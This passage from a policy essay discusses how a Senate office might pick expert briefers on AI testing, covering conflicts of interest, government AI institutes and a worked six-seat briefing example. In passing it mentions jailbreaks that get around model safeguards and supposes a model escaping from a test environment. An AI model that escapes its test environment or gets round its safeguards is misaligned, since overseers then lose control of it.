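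Small organisations also need money to take part. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) proposes a group of about 30 members to help the European Commission enforce this law on online platforms. The group would include independent experts, civil-society organisations and regulators, and the outside experts could ask for payment. The Commission could pay them from the supervisory fees that the largest platforms already owe, so the companies would fund the scrutiny without choosing who carries it out.

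Choosing experts this way takes time. The United Nations took about six months to appoint the members of its panel after creating it, but a senator may want advice within days of an incident. A legislature could advertise once a year for experts to join a standing list, record their interests in advance, and draw on the list whenever it needs a briefing.

### Inviting people who disagree

A committee can also invite people because they disagree. Krishna and Morgan's model, described earlier, supports this when the experts have opposite biases. At the 2023 forum where actors and film studios argued over digital copies of performers, for example, each side knew the other's weak points and had a reason to raise them.

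A Senate rule for hearings already lets minority-party members of a committee call their own witnesses for at least one day. But disagreements about AI don't closely follow party lines. If the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had each chosen one witness, senators might have heard two people in favour of licensing. Private briefings have no such rule, and in September 2026 Bernie Sanders chose three speakers who all took extreme risk seriously.

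A committee could instead write down the question it has to decide and invite the best advocate for each answer. For a bill on AI testing, it might ask who should run the tests. One speaker could argue that developers should run them, and another that the government should.

This method can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. It can also leave out anyone whose complaint falls outside the chosen question. For example, a debate between OpenAI and a safety group about who tests for biological weapons would not cover the concerns of a nurse who has to follow an AI system's advice. The chair should therefore tell senators how widely specialists share each view, and let the speakers challenge the wording of the question.

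### Experts on the public payroll

Britain and the United States have hired technical specialists to test advanced models for the government. The UK AI Security Institute began as a task force in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its American counterpart, NIST's AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Staff at these institutes can compare models from several companies, which a developer's own scientists usually can't do before release.

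The best-qualified specialists for government often come from AI companies. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the task force's first chair, had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to sell holdings that conflicted with the job. Selling holdings addresses the financial interest but doesn't change friendships or habits of thought. In their table of remedies, Wei and colleagues suggest stronger conflict-of-interest reviews and better pay for regulators, but they offer no remedy for cultural capture and call for more research on it.

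Hiring from safety groups has been just as contentious. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute, because they thought his links to effective altruism could compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano had helped develop the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, so few people knew more about the systems he would examine. The Commerce Department appointed him a month later. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in 2025.

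Her move doesn't show that she had favoured Anthropic. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and colleagues may suspect this even when it isn't true. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have tested would help, though it would make some specialists less willing to take the government job.

The Trump administration has encouraged more movement between companies and government. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, created ways for private-sector workers to gain experience in federal jobs and would not rule out the risk of conflicts of interest. Kupor was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he is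 now one of the force's four leaders. Federal employees are therefore not necessarily independent of the industry.

Government testers also depend on companies for access. British and American testing has relied mostly on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes a finding could become less helpful next time. A legal duty to provide access would remove that threat. Reporting would also help, and Wei and colleagues recommend it as a way to verify what companies tell officials. Stan writes that Emil Michael, another of the task force's leaders, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Officials could compare those warnings with what the same companies say at briefings.

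### Six seats, one hour

Suppose a Senate office has to fill six seats at a one-hour briefing on how to test frontier models, and twelve people are available. The table ranks them by how much they know about such tests and shows whom the office would choose under each of three rules. The no-ties rule excludes anyone who works for, owns part of or has recently taken money from an AI company.

| Rank | Candidate | Expertise only | No ties | Balance |
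|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of testing at a frontier developer | Yes | | Yes |
| 2 | Head of testing at a rival frontier developer | Yes | | |
| 3 | Professor who advises three frontier developers | Yes | | |
| 4 | Tester at a safety group funded by a foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Safety scientist at a company that sells AI computing | Yes | | |
| 6 | Government tester | Yes | Yes | |
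| 7 | Engineer at an open-weight developer | | | Yes |
| 8 | University specialist in measurement | | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Retired aviation safety regulator | | Yes | |
| 10 | Founder of an AI start-up with 20 staff | | | Yes |
| 11 | Nurse whose hospital uses AI, nominated by a union | | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Civil-rights lawyer | | Yes | |

Under the expertise rule, senators hear from the people who have seen the most models fail, including failures that never became public. But four of the six earn money from frontier developers, and they may all agree that developers should run their own tests. None of the six could explain from experience how a $2 million test would affect a small company, or which rules an open-weight developer couldn't follow. Senators also wouldn't learn whether a model that passes a laboratory test behaves the same way on a hospital ward.

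Under the no-ties rule, senators hear from people with no obvious financial reason to mislead them, and the aviation regulator can describe how another industry handles dangerous technology. But the rule excludes both heads of testing, so senators get no direct account of how developers decide that a model is safe to release. The government tester may know, but agreements with the companies may prevent her from telling them.

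The rule is meant to limit the influence of large companies, but it also excludes two of their competitors, the start-up founder and the open-weight engineer, because they make their living from AI too. A frontier developer can still send someone to the senators' offices the next day, while the founder may not be able to afford the trip.

The balance rule gives one seat each to a large developer, an open-weight developer, a small developer, a safety group, the people affected and a scientist without a direct stake. Senators would hear at least three objections to the same bill. The large developer might accept expensive tests but resist outside control of them. The small developer's founder would worry about the fixed cost, and the open-weight developer's engineer would worry about a duty to monitor users. A nurse representing the people affected might not mind who pays for the tests, as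 long as someone tests the product she has to use.

A balanced panel loses some depth. This one leaves out the second developer, who could have noticed if the first gave an evasive answer, and the government tester, the only person who had compared models from both. It also leaves out the civil-rights lawyer, so senators may hear little about discrimination. A union could also object that three of the six seats still went to companies. Those companies want different things, but all three might oppose a strict law.

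Time is short under any of the rules. If senators use half the hour for questions, each guest gets five minutes to speak.

The best rule depends on what the senators want to know. If they want to find out why a model escaped from a test environment, they need to hear from the people who were there, and the expertise rule comes closest to selecting them. Li's finding that closely connected reviewers improved the NIH's decisions is a reason not to exclude such people automatically. If the senators are deciding what a law should require, the balance rule is better because they need to know who would bear the costs. They could recover some of the knowledge lost under that rule by sending written questions to the second developer and the government tester before the meeting.

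### What a legislature could do cheaply

A Senate committee wouldn't need a new law to publish its list of briefing speakers a few days in advance, with each speaker's employer, shares, recent clients and main funders. Critics could then object to a list with six company scientists on it while there was still time to change it. The House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses at its hearings to declare certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. The Senate committee could ask its speakers about money from AI companies and from foundations that fund AI advocacy, which would take each speaker a few minutes to answer.

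Each guest could also submit a two-page statement, which the committee would publish after removing any security details. Guests could still speak frankly in the room, but the public would have a record of what each guest had asked for.

A right of reply would help people who weren't invited. The committee could accept short responses to the published statements for ten days and send them to every senator who attended. An open-weight developer could then correct a claim that open-weight models are impossible to test, even if only closed developers had attended. Staff would have to group repeated points, or a company could bury the useful replies by sending dozens of its own.

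For a small amount of public money, governments can cover travel for people whom no company sponsors. In 2015 an FDA committee held a hearing on a drug for low sexual desire in women. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that many of the speakers who urged approval had received money from the drug's maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, for expenses such as travel, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug. These speakers may have sincerely wanted it, but patients who opposed it or were undecided had no company to pay for their travel. If a trip to Washington costs $1,500, a committee could bring a nurse, a founder and a civil-rights lawyer for $4,500.

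In-house technical staff would cost more, but they could help with every briefing. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists studied technical questions for both parties under a board split equally between Democrats and Republicans. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost a little over $20 million a year. A single committee could start with three AI specialists for about $600,000 a year, about a fifth of what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

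These specialists could read a developer's test results before a briefing and tell senators which answers to press for. They could also find less famous experts whom senators would otherwise never hear about. They would have to follow strict rules on shares and outside income, and wait a year or two before working for a company they had dealt with. The committee would need to pay them well enough to stay, because developers would try to hire them.
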